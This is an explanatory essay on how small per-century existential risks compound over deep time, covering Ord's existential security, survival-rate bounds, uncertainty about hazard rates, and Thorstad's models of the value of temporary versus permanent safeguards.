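# Cumulative catastrophe risk over deep time and the case for permanent safeguards

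## What is the argument for permanent safeguards?

The argument for permanent safeguards comes from the study of existential risks, which are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A danger that looks negligible within one lifetime becomes close to certain over a long enough period, unless it shrinks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, and Earth should stay habitable for complex life for roughly another 500 million to one billion years. If humanity is to last for even a small part of that time, the danger has to be kept low century after century. Some writers conclude that this requires protections that later generations cannot undo.

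The reasoning has five steps:

1. Each century carries some chance of existential catastrophe.
2. If that chance does not fall, catastrophe becomes nearly certain over a long enough time.
3. So humanity must make the chance low and keep it low.
4. Only lasting protections can do that.
5. Protections last only if people entrench them, which means putting them beyond the reach of later change.

The first three steps require little more than arithmetic, definitions and the wish to survive. Most of the dispute is about the last two, especially the move from "lasting" to "entrenched" safeguards.

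### What counts as a catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". He explained in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, also called *The Precipice* (2020), that this potential is the whole range of futures people could still bring about. An engineered virus that killed everyone would eliminate all of those futures, and a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never rebuild would eliminate nearly all of them. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe because civilisation there did not collapse.

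On Ord's definition, a permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies in it. The Formation Research survey *what is lock in* describes the forms of dystopia that Ord distinguishes. In an "undesired" dystopia, hardly anyone wants the world they live in, but its structure stops them from coordinating to change it. In an "enforced" one, a small group imposes it on the rest. In a "desired" one, people mistakenly want the world they have, which falls far short of what they could have achieved. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord gives the example of a few people who live well, oppress most of the others, and hold their position with surveillance, lie detection or genetic engineering more advanced than anything available today. "It would be the lock-in which is the catastrophe," Ord said. The catastrophe happens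 when escape becomes impossible, however long the misery then goes on. For the same reason, he excludes slow drift. If a civilisation could turn back at any time for millions of years and never does, it has failed to achieve its potential but has not suffered a catastrophe by his definition.

Writers on AI define existential catastrophe similarly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a catastrophe as existential if it permanently ends humanity's biological survival, capacity to sustain a civilisation, or meaningful agency.

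Counting tyranny as a catastrophe, as well as extinction, makes the argument harder to complete. If only extinction counted, one could defend almost any world authority that kept people alive. But a safeguard that became an irremovable tyranny would itself be one of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent.

### From risk to safeguard

The *risk per century* is the chance of existential catastrophe in a given century, if none has happened before it. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a hazard rate, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a monthly one to model the loss of human control over AI. Ord estimates the risk this century at about one in six, the chance of rolling a one on a die. The odds are the same on each roll, but the *cumulative risk*, the chance of having rolled a one at some point, grows with every roll.

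The first step of the argument is that every century carries some risk. For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, humanity's long survival limits how high that risk can be. If natural risk had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving the 2,000 centuries of human existence would have been about two in a billion. Ord infers that the true figure is below roughly one in 2,000 per century, and perhaps near one in 10,000, which is small but above zero. No such record exists for dangers that people create, since nuclear weapons are less than a century old, and estimates of these dangers differ widely. The philosopher William MacAskill, a colleague of Ord's, put the total risk for this century below 1 percent at a time when Ord put it at one in six. The first step holds under either estimate. The most serious challenge to it is the hope that people living around many different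 stars would no longer share a single fate.

The second step, from constant risk to near-certain catastrophe, depends on the kind of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates state hazard, the danger that accrues each month a dangerous AI model exists, from step hazard, the danger of building a stronger one. The distinction also applies to other technologies. A stockpile of warheads is a state hazard. The first atomic test was a step hazard. Some of the scientists involved feared that the explosion might set off a reaction that would burn away the oceans, and that worry ended once the test had passed safely. If all the danger lay in a limited number of such steps, the total would stop growing when the steps ran out. Ord allows for this, noting that the number of new human-made dangers may be finite. The case for permanent safeguards therefore needs at least some hazards that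 continue over time, though these can be small and still add up to near-certain catastrophe.

The third step calls for what Ord names *existential security*, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential security* defines it as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". This definition obscures the fact that a risk that is merely low and stable still adds up, so the risk must be minute or keep falling. Ord does not ask for zero risk, which he calls an impossible target, and he thinks attempts to reach it might backfire. An example of existential security would be a world in which every laboratory able to build a pandemic virus worked under reliable controls, and people brought each new technology under similar control as it arrived.

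The *time of perils* is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the next few centuries. Nuclear weapons would be a typical peril if people could destroy themselves with them for a few centuries but then learned how not to. The *post-peril risk* is the risk per century that remains after the dangerous period. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the present period can last only "a handful of centuries", because nobody survives many centuries at a one-in-six risk per century. This reasoning shows that the period will end, but it could end in extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that high risk makes surviving any one century less valuable unless the time of perils is real, which raises the question of how much more lasting safety is worth than temporary safety.

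A *safeguard* is any rule, institution, technology or physical change that lowers the risk of catastrophe. Ord recommends a modest one, that every company making DNA to order should screen its orders for dangerous pathogens. At the other extreme, *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes seven long-term threats to the biosphere and a set of physical safeguards that could keep the planet habitable for 100 trillion years, until the last stars go out. The calculation assumes that somebody will maintain the equipment throughout, and the study leaves how a civilisation might ensure this to later research. So even physical safeguards last only as long as a society maintains them. The fourth step, that only lasting protections will do, is open to a different doubt, because the risk might fall without them if people grow more careful or technology stops producing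 new dangers.

An *entrenched constraint* is a safeguard that its designers have made very difficult or impossible for later people to change. One example would be a world treaty that bans a class of engineered viruses and has no procedure for amendment or withdrawal. MacAskill describes a stronger version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), in which a dominant world power gives a highly capable AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution and the means to do so. The world power stores copies of the system in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that its successors have not drifted. MacAskill thinks a constitution enforced this way could operate indefinitely.

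*Lock-in* is the broader idea, and MacAskill finds it awkward to define. The best definition he knows of, from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is the plainest case. MacAskill's own example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. The winning regime might later change a great deal, but the contest would still have narrowed what the far future could look like. The definition doesn't require society to be frozen or bad, or anyone to have intended the lock-in. Entrenchment, by contrast, is deliberate and can fail. The drafters of an unamendable treaty have entrenched a ban, but if a later government tears the treaty up, they have not locked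 anything in.

Because of that gap, the fifth step needs the most support. Its defenders have to show that lasting safety requires unchangeable rules and that such rules can last, even though human institutions have a mixed record and advanced AI has no record at all. They also have to address the possibility that institutions that correct their own errors might do as well, and the risk that an unchangeable rule might fall into the wrong hands or stay in force after circumstances have made it dangerous.

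### From Sagan to Ord

In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan was one of the researchers who worked out that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could chill the planet. In a 1983 essay he estimated that extinction would prevent some 500 trillion people from being born, if humanity would otherwise last ten million years. A decade later, in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined intelligent beings on many worlds discovering science, and with it the means to destroy themselves. Some of these civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive what Sagan called the time of perils, while the others perish. He blamed the danger on power that had outgrown wisdom, and he expected survivors to need changed institutions and changed characters as well as limits. He did not say who should set the limits, or whether anyone should be able to lift them.

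Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, had reached a similar view of the period by different reasoning. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the next few centuries will be the most important in human history, and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that if humanity survives these centuries, its descendants could end the risks by spreading through the galaxy. In Sagan's account the survivors instead restrain themselves, and only that account leads naturally to permanent rules.

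MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that this period is not the hinge. As Ord summarised the worry to Wiblin and colleagues, if humanity might last a million centuries, the starting odds that this one matters most are about one in a million, and the evidence about our own time may be too fuzzy to raise them much. Sagan similarly reckoned that a visitor dropped onto Earth at a random moment would have less than a one in 10 million chance of landing in this period, and he took that as a measure of how remarkable the period is. Ord replies to MacAskill that the odds should not be spread evenly. An event that can happen only once, such as extinction, is more likely to come early than late, and since about 5 percent of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, he puts the starting odds nearer one in 20. He concedes that the same method gives odd results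 when applied to the past, because it implies that the decisive moment has almost certainly already passed.

The case for permanent safeguards does not depend on Parfit's remark that we live during the hinge of history, because a constant risk adds up over time whether or not this century is special. The remark does affect how urgent the work is. If it is true, the people now alive have to build the protections; otherwise, they can leave more of the work to successors who may know better.

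### Preserving and protecting

Ord adopted Sagan's diagnosis, renamed the time of perils "the Precipice", and added a three-phase plan that he calls a grand strategy for humanity. In the first phase, humanity reaches existential security. In the second, the *long reflection*, people take as long as they need to work out what a good future would be, aiming for conclusions that would still convince people a thousand years later. In the third, humanity achieves its potential by acting on those conclusions. Reflection comes before action because some choices, such as what to do with the resources of other star systems, may be irreversible.

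Within the first phase, Ord distinguishes two tasks. *Preserving* humanity's potential means getting through the immediate dangers that could strike in the next few decades. *Protecting* it means establishing "lasting safeguards" against dangers over the long run, so that it becomes "almost impossible to fail". He compares this to putting out the fires in a burning building, then fitting alarms and sprinklers. For example, renewing an arms treaty that is about to lapse would help preserve humanity's potential, while founding an institution to spot and manage each new class of weapon would help protect it. The two tasks can happen at the same time, and both draw on what Ord calls a risk budget for the whole of the future.

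Ord's programme thus includes permanent protection, but he does not explicitly ask for protections that nobody can change. His safeguards are largely norms and institutions that make humanity more patient and prudent, along with a general resilience to disaster. He says they need not foresee every future risk, as long as they set humanity on a course where people take new risks seriously and manage them from the start. An institution that did this for thousands of years would have to revise its own rules many times.

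The order of the phases also counts against early entrenchment, because any rule that people fix permanently in the first phase settles part of what the long reflection was supposed to decide. Supporters of entrenchment can answer that a few prohibitions, such as a ban on building weapons that could kill everyone, would close off very little worth having. But to get from Ord's position to theirs, they also need to claim that if each generation is free to amend a safeguard, one of them will eventually abolish it or let it decay. Ord does not make that claim.

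## How does a small risk per century add up, and how fast must it fall?

The second step of the argument uses repeated multiplication to get from a constant risk to near-certain catastrophe. If the risk per century is r, humanity's chance of surviving one century is 1 − r. Its chance of surviving two is (1 − r) × (1 − r), because it has to survive the first and then the second, and its chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. When r is small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. Halving the risk therefore doubles how long humanity can expect to last.

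If the risk per century stays at r, the average wait before a catastrophe is 1/r centuries. At 1 percent, that is 100 centuries, or 10,000 years. A few very long waits raise this average, so the chance that the catastrophe has already happened passes one half sooner, after 69 centuries.

| Constant risk per century | Average wait | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries (100,000 years) | Chance of surviving 10 million centuries (a billion years) |
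|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 600 years | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| One in 10,000 | 1 million years | 90% | effectively zero |
| One in a million | 100 million years | 99.9% | 0.005% |
| One in 95 million | 9.5 billion years | 99.999% | 90% |

To have a 90 percent chance of surviving the billion years that Earth could stay habitable, humanity would need a constant risk of about one in 95 million per century. At a constant risk of one in a million, each century would be about 170,000 times safer than Ord thinks this one is, but humanity would still have only one chance in 22,000 of lasting that long.

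### What anyone knows about the rate

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on natural extinction risk. The survival record covers all natural hazards together, while adding up the odds for asteroids, supervolcanoes and so on would miss any that nobody has noticed yet. They calculated how likely our species would have been to last 200,000 years at each possible annual extinction rate. At one in 14,000 per year, the chance is about one in a million, so they treat rates that high as all but impossible. At one in 87,000 per year, it is about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival is one in 870,000 per year.

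Those annual figures come to roughly one in 140, one in 870 and one in 8,700 per century. Ord's rounder figure of one in 2,000 falls between the last two.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the objection that a long record might just be luck, since only survivors can do this calculation, and found that it changes the results little. If the ability to study fossils arises by chance, then in a world with a high extinction rate, the few species that acquire it would mostly do so early and look back on a short past. A long past is therefore still evidence of a low rate, and in the simplest version of the model the bounds move by less than a factor of two. We could learn almost nothing from the record if science always took about 200,000 years to appear and could never come sooner, but they think such a rigid timetable is implausible.

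Even the tightest of these bounds is about 11,000 times higher than the risk of one in 95 million per century that a billion-year future requires. The true natural rate may be far below the bound, but we cannot show that from survival alone. By the same reasoning, a species would need a survival record of some 22 billion years, longer than the age of the universe, to bring the bound down that far. Any good grounds for saying that humanity is safe on this scale would therefore have to come from understanding the hazards one by one.

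Estimates of the risks that people create are opinions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events). The median expert put the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within some five-year period before 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15 percent if AI progress is rapid. A catastrophe that killed just over 10 percent of people would leave more than seven billion alive, so these are not estimates of extinction.

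*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked a more relevant question and got higher answers. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. Such summits tend to attract people who already think the risk is large. A reader's comment on the results cited an earlier forecasting tournament with a broader set of participants, where the 5th and 95th percentile answers for extinction by AI before 2100 were about one in a million and 37 percent.

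In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a number like this sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The objection has some merit. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, explains that data are scarce because anything able to kill everyone must be either very rare or unprecedented, which leaves few past cases to count.

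Over the long run, though, most of this disagreement makes little difference. At a constant risk of 25 percent per century, the average wait for a catastrophe is 400 years, and at a constant 1 percent it is 10,000. Both are tiny compared with a million years. The long-run outcome depends on whether the risk falls, and how quickly.

### The condition for lasting for ever

If the risk varies by century, with values r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the chance of surviving every century is the infinite product (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …. This product is greater than zero exactly when no single century's risk is 1 and the risks add up to a finite number.

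If the risk in a century is r, the chance of surviving it is 1 − r, which is never larger than e^(−r). The chance of surviving n centuries is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n risks, and it shrinks to zero if that sum grows without limit. If instead the whole sum is finite, then beyond some century the remaining risks total less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in a stretch of time cannot exceed the sum of the risks in that stretch, so the chance of surviving every century from then on is better than even. Only a finite number of centuries come before that point, and each has a positive chance of survival, so the chance of surviving all centuries is positive too.

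*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) studies how data, a species or a civilisation might last indefinitely. Eubanks calls a sequence of survival chances "survivable" if their product stays above zero. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) notes the same condition for continuous time, where something has some chance of lasting for ever if its accumulated hazard stays bounded.

Ord's example in *The Precipice* starts at 1 percent and cuts the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on. The risks add up to 10 percent, and the chance of surviving all of them is 90.46 percent. About two thirds of the total danger falls in the first thousand years. After some 130 centuries the risk would drop below the table's one in 95 million and keep falling. Eubanks measures such a schedule by the number of periods at the initial risk that would be as dangerous as the entire infinite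 future. For Ord's schedule that number is ten, so the entire future is no more dangerous than a thousand years at a steady 1 percent.

This is the idea behind Ord's *risk budget*, which treats the total risk humanity can take over its whole future as a non-renewable resource that generations must share carefully. Under the condition above, a 90 percent chance of surviving requires the risks of all future centuries to add up to no more than about 10.5 percent. Ord's estimate of the risk this century, one in six, already exceeds that budget. MacAskill's estimate of less than 1 percent would use less than a tenth of it.

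The starting risk matters as much as how fast it falls. If the risk begins at one in six and falls by a tenth each century, as in Ord's example, the chance of surviving forever is about 17 percent. If it halves each century, the chance is about 70 percent. However fast the risk falls, the chance cannot exceed 83 percent, because the risk this century is already one in six. Ord thinks a steady decline may be easier than it sounds, since one piece of work can lower the risk in many centuries.

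### For ever is not the same as a billion years

A risk can shrink towards zero and still fail the condition. Suppose the risk in century n is 1 percent divided by n, so that it runs 1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.33 percent, 0.25 percent and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. A slightly faster decline would be enough to meet the condition. If the risk were 1 percent divided by n to the power 1.01, the sum would be finite and humanity would have a chance of lasting for ever.

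If the risk in century n is 1 percent divided by n, doom is certain eventually, but it would probably take a very long time. Humanity would have about an 85 percent chance of surviving a billion years and about a 75 percent chance of surviving 100 trillion years, when the last stars go out. The chance would not fall to one half until around 10^32 years from now, so the certainty of eventual doom is the wrong reason to worry about this schedule.

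Michael Aird, who has written about Ord's idea of existential security, points out that the risk need not fall forever if something else, such as the death of the stars, limits the future. The risk can stay constant if it is low enough. In his example, the future lasts a trillion years and the risk stays at one in 100 trillion per year, which gives a total risk of about 1 percent. The useful quantity is the sum of the risks up to the chosen horizon. Over a million years, a constant risk of about one in 95,000 per century would give a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. That level of risk is still far below any current estimate of the risk from human activity, but it is a thousand times less demanding than the billion-year figure.

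### Copies, and what they cannot protect against

Eubanks uses hard drives to show how the risk could keep falling century after century without each safeguard having to be better than the last. Suppose a drive has a 50 percent chance of failing in any year. The owner of some valuable data adds one drive a year, each in an independent location, and replaces any that fail by copying the data from those that still work. In year n there are n drives, and the data are lost only if all n fail in the same year. The annual risks are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, and the data have a 28.9 percent chance of lasting for ever. Most of the danger comes when there are only one or two drives, and an owner who began with five would have a 94 percent chance.

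So adding one independent copy per period is enough to give a positive chance of surviving indefinitely, even if each copy is quite unreliable. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) reached a similar result in *Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies*, provided the copies multiply fast enough. The copies might be people, settlements, seed banks or archives.

The result depends entirely on the copies failing independently. Eubanks adds a constant yearly chance, however small, of a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a giant comet hitting the planet, destroys all the copies at once. The chance of lasting for ever then returns to zero, because the owner again faces a fixed risk that compounds, and adding drives does not reduce it. A common-cause risk of one in 10,000 per century likewise limits humanity's prospects to the third row of the table or worse, whatever the number of copies.

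Suppose 200 governments separately enforce a treaty against engineered viruses, all using the same screening software. If a coup stops enforcement in one country, the other 199 can continue, but a flaw in the software would affect all 200 at once. Adding a 201st government would slightly reduce the risk from failures in individual countries, but not the risk from a software flaw. Eubanks also considers a civilisation with no copies, which would have to keep getting better at predicting its surroundings.

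### When nobody knows the rate

Everything so far has treated the risk as a known number, and it isn't one. This changes the arithmetic more than one might expect.

Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that the risk is a constant 1 percent per century and gives the other 10 percent to a constant rate of one in 100 million. Humanity's overall chance of surviving a million centuries is the average of its chances under the two hypotheses, weighted by the confidence in each. Those chances are practically zero at the high rate and 99 percent at the low rate, so the overall chance is 9.9 percent. Averaging the two rates first and then compounding gives the wrong answer, because it treats the risk as 0.9 percent in every century, which makes the chance of survival zero to more than 3,900 decimal places.

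The shortcut goes wrong because it ignores the evidence that survival would provide. If humanity were still around after 100 centuries, this person should be only 77 percent confident in the high rate. That confidence would fall to about 6 percent after 500 centuries and 0.04 percent after 1,000. The effective risk, averaged over both hypotheses, would fall with it. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) gives the general result for two constant rates, which is that the overall failure rate declines over time toward the lower one.

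Ord's *The Lindy Effect* extends this to a range of possible rates. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have a longer expected future the longer they have already lasted. Ord shows that the effect can appear even when things don't grow sturdier with age, although people often take it as a sign that they do. For example, the longer a radioactive atom of unknown half-life goes without decaying, the more likely it is to be of a long-lived kind, though the atom itself has not changed. Likewise, a civilisation facing a constant but unknown risk would gradually learn, as it survived, that the risk had always been low.

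*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two ways of treating a 5 percent annual chance of nuclear war. If the rate is known and fixed, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.6 percent. If 5 percent is only a starting estimate, revised downwards as peaceful years go by, the chance is 17 percent. The post uses a deliberately high rate to make the gap visible. With more realistic inputs, the chance of a war within the century is 76 percent under the fixed rate and 57 percent under the revised one, a smaller difference but not a trivial one.

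A fixed risk still makes catastrophe certain in the infinite limit, even if the rate is unknown, as long as the rate is certainly above zero. In the 90–10 example, catastrophe still comes eventually, typically after some 10 billion years under the lower rate. But concluding that catastrophe is nearly certain within a million years, or a billion, requires knowing the rate, or at least being nearly certain that it is not tiny.

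How much uncertainty helps depends on how a person spreads their confidence across possible rates. Suppose someone thinks every constant rate between zero and 1 percent per century is equally likely. On Ord's formula, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is then about 10 percent, against less than 1 percent if the rate were known to be the average, 0.5 percent. Over a billion years, the chance drops to about 0.001 percent, because the person puts so little confidence on rates near one in 95 million. Ord points out that the effect requires that the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If a person is sure that it exceeds some floor, say one in 10,000, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially, as it does with a known rate. The effect can persist if the hazard grows no faster than some power of time, but not if it grows exponentially.

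In practice, then, a long-run forecast mostly reflects how much confidence the forecaster gives to very low rates. To test how much such choices matter, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The estimates used Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound on natural risk, forecasts of extinction by 2100, and several fitted models that let the hazard change over time in different ways. One model had a time of perils, another moved between several stages of risk, and a third made the risk depend on the growth of technology and of the ability to govern it. The median estimates ranged from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, and nearly all of that spread came from the choice of model.

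### A few filters instead of a steady rate

Human-made risk would stop compounding if all of it came from step hazards, a limited number of hard transitions that a civilisation either gets through or doesn't. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the distinction between state and step hazards, and counts natural dangers mostly as states and advanced AI as perhaps the clearest step. Since most writers on the subject think human-made dangers far outweigh natural ones, the entry concludes that most existential risk probably lies in transitions. A comment on the nuclear forecasting post makes the same point about Ord's one in six, and argues against extending it to later centuries as a constant rate because AI accounts for the largest part of it.

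*Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) presents a simple model in which a civilisation faces N independent threats. With no information about any of them, the model treats every survival rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The average chance of surviving each threat is then one half, so the chance of surviving all of them is 1/2^N, or 25 percent for two threats and about 3 percent for five. The risk depends on the number of threats rather than on time, so a civilisation that has survived its last threat could go on for a billion years without the odds getting any worse.

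They then make a controversial adjustment. If most civilisations lasted a long time and grew enormous, most people would live in enormous civilisations. We do not, which on this reasoning is evidence that long-lived civilisations are rare. If there is a single threat and long-lived civilisations are a million times larger than short-lived ones, the adjustment cuts the chance of long-term survival from 50 percent to about 7 percent. The three physicists disagree about an assumption that would cancel the adjustment.

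Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* shows how the two kinds of risk combine. On a graph of humanity's chance of survival over time, an ongoing risk is a steady downward slope, while a transition is a sudden drop. The size of the drop matters, but its date usually matters only if delay makes the transition more or less dangerous or if the transition changes the slope that follows. Reducing an ongoing risk is worth more the sooner it happens. A single technology can bring both kinds of risk, as nuclear weapons did.

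The filters view is weak as an answer to compounding because it needs the risk per century after the last filter to be close to zero, and passing the filters does not guarantee that. If humanity has an even chance of getting through all its transitions, and afterwards faces only natural hazards at one in 10,000 per century, which Ord thinks may be about right, its chance of lasting a million years is 18 percent. Its chance of lasting a billion years is effectively zero unless people also learn to deflect asteroids and survive eruptions.

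## How much more is lasting safety worth than temporary safety?

Preventing a catastrophe this century is worth more the longer humanity survives afterwards, so the value of any protection depends on later dangers. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* extends models by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to work out how strong that dependence is. Thorstad challenges the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty, for instance. Many people who make this claim also think the risk is very high, which he represents as 20 percent per century. He argues that the two beliefs undermine each other unless the risk will soon fall a long way and stay low. He grants his opponents' usual ethical assumptions that value adds up across everyone who will ever live and that the best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

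### Safety for one century

Thorstad's simple model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that the risk of catastrophe per century is a constant, r, and that every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing has value after one. The expected value of the future is then v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …], which equals v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

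Suppose people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If it survives, the expected total value, counting this century, is v/r, where v is the value of one century. Multiplying the two gives a gain of fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20 percent risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. Halving a 2 percent risk raises it by one percentage point, and survival is worth 50 centuries. Both gains are worth half a century. Even eliminating all risk for the next hundred years would be worth only one century.

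Percentage points may be a fairer measure of risk reduction, since halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one. By that measure, a temporary reduction of a given size is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off a 20 percent risk is worth a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2 percent risk is worth half a century.

The case for temporary safety also gains little from supposing that later centuries will be worth more, with more people living better lives, unless civilisation was already likely to last. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity settled space in every direction, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth about 60 centuries, while the same proportional cut in a 0.02 percent risk is worth 75 billion.

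### Safety that lasts

Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century would gain (f/(1 − f)) × (v/r). At a risk of 20 percent per century, a permanent 10 percent cut is worth five ninths of a century, and a permanent 90 percent cut is worth 45 centuries. The second figure is still modest because a risk of 2 percent per century remains, so the expected future grows only from four centuries to 49. Perfect safety for 45 centuries, followed by a return to 20 percent, would be worth as much as the permanent 90 percent cut.

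A permanent safeguard is worth 1/((1 − f)r) times as much as one that cuts risk by the same fraction for only one century. This factor is the average number of centuries until a catastrophe if the permanent safeguard is in place.

The same model also covers safeguards that last for a while and then lapse. If a safeguard cuts the risk from r to s for P centuries, it is worth v × (1 − (1 − s)^P) × (1/s − 1/r). With a starting risk of 20 percent, the values in centuries are:

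| How long the safeguard lasts | Risk cut to 2% | Risk cut to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 centuries | 8.2 | 10 |
| 100 centuries | 39 | 99 |
| 1,000 centuries | 45 | 951 |
| For ever | 45 | 9,995 |

Over a single century, a nearly perfect safeguard is hardly better than one that leaves a 2 percent risk per century. If both last forever, the nearly perfect one is worth more than 200 times as much. The values in the 2 percent column stop growing because a civilisation at that level of risk will probably have ended before longer protection could help it. Permanence therefore adds much value only if the total remaining risk from all sources is tiny. An unbreakable treaty against engineered viruses would add little if war and other technologies kept the total at 2 percent.

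These sums count centuries but leave out what life in them would be like. Suppose a world authority permanently cut the risk per century from 20 percent to 0.01 percent, but destroyed 99.9 percent of the value of every century. The future would be worth ten of today's centuries, compared with four without the authority, so the authority comes out ahead in the model. Ord would call that world a catastrophe in its own right. If life under the authority were worse than nothing, making it last would multiply the harm.

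### When the danger will pass

Thorstad thinks the best hope for his opponents is the time of perils. In his model of it, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a post-peril risk of q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The first term covers the perilous centuries and is at most one century. The second is the chance that the cut prevents a catastrophe this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining peril, times the value of the safe future. The table shows the value, in centuries, of a 10 percent cut if the risk during the peril is 20 percent.

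| Post-peril risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(In one passage Thorstad gives the post-peril risk for the 160-century case as 0.1 percent, but his formula and his own table both require 0.01 percent.)

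If the risk never falls, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. In the best case in the table, that same cut is worth 1,600 times as much. If the post-peril risk were one in 95 million, the level that gives a 90 percent chance of lasting a billion years, the cut would be worth about 1.5 million centuries.

A long period of peril sharply reduces this value because each extra century at 20 percent risk multiplies the second term by 0.8. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to improve their odds of surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

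Anyone who thinks this century's risk is high, and that reducing it matters more than anything else, is therefore also assuming that lasting safety is achievable over the next million years. The value of a permanent safeguard depends greatly on where that safety comes from, which the model leaves open. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century but would fall by itself to 0.01 percent after two centuries. A safeguard that brought the fall forward by one century would be worth about 1,600 centuries. If the risk would otherwise stay at 20 percent forever, a safeguard that cut it to 0.01 percent from the next century onwards would be worth about 8,000. In that second case, raising the chance of founding such a safeguard by one percentage point would be worth 80 centuries, or 800 times as much as a 10 percent cut in this century's risk alone.

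### Small cuts in cumulative risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth a hundred million lives. He supposed that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this calculation works only if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years.

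To have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but solving (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8 gives 1.8, and the correction does not affect his point. The required risk is about 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 percent that many of Bostrom's allies estimate for this century. On this reading, the seemingly tiny reduction in risk is enormous, and it would have to hold in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

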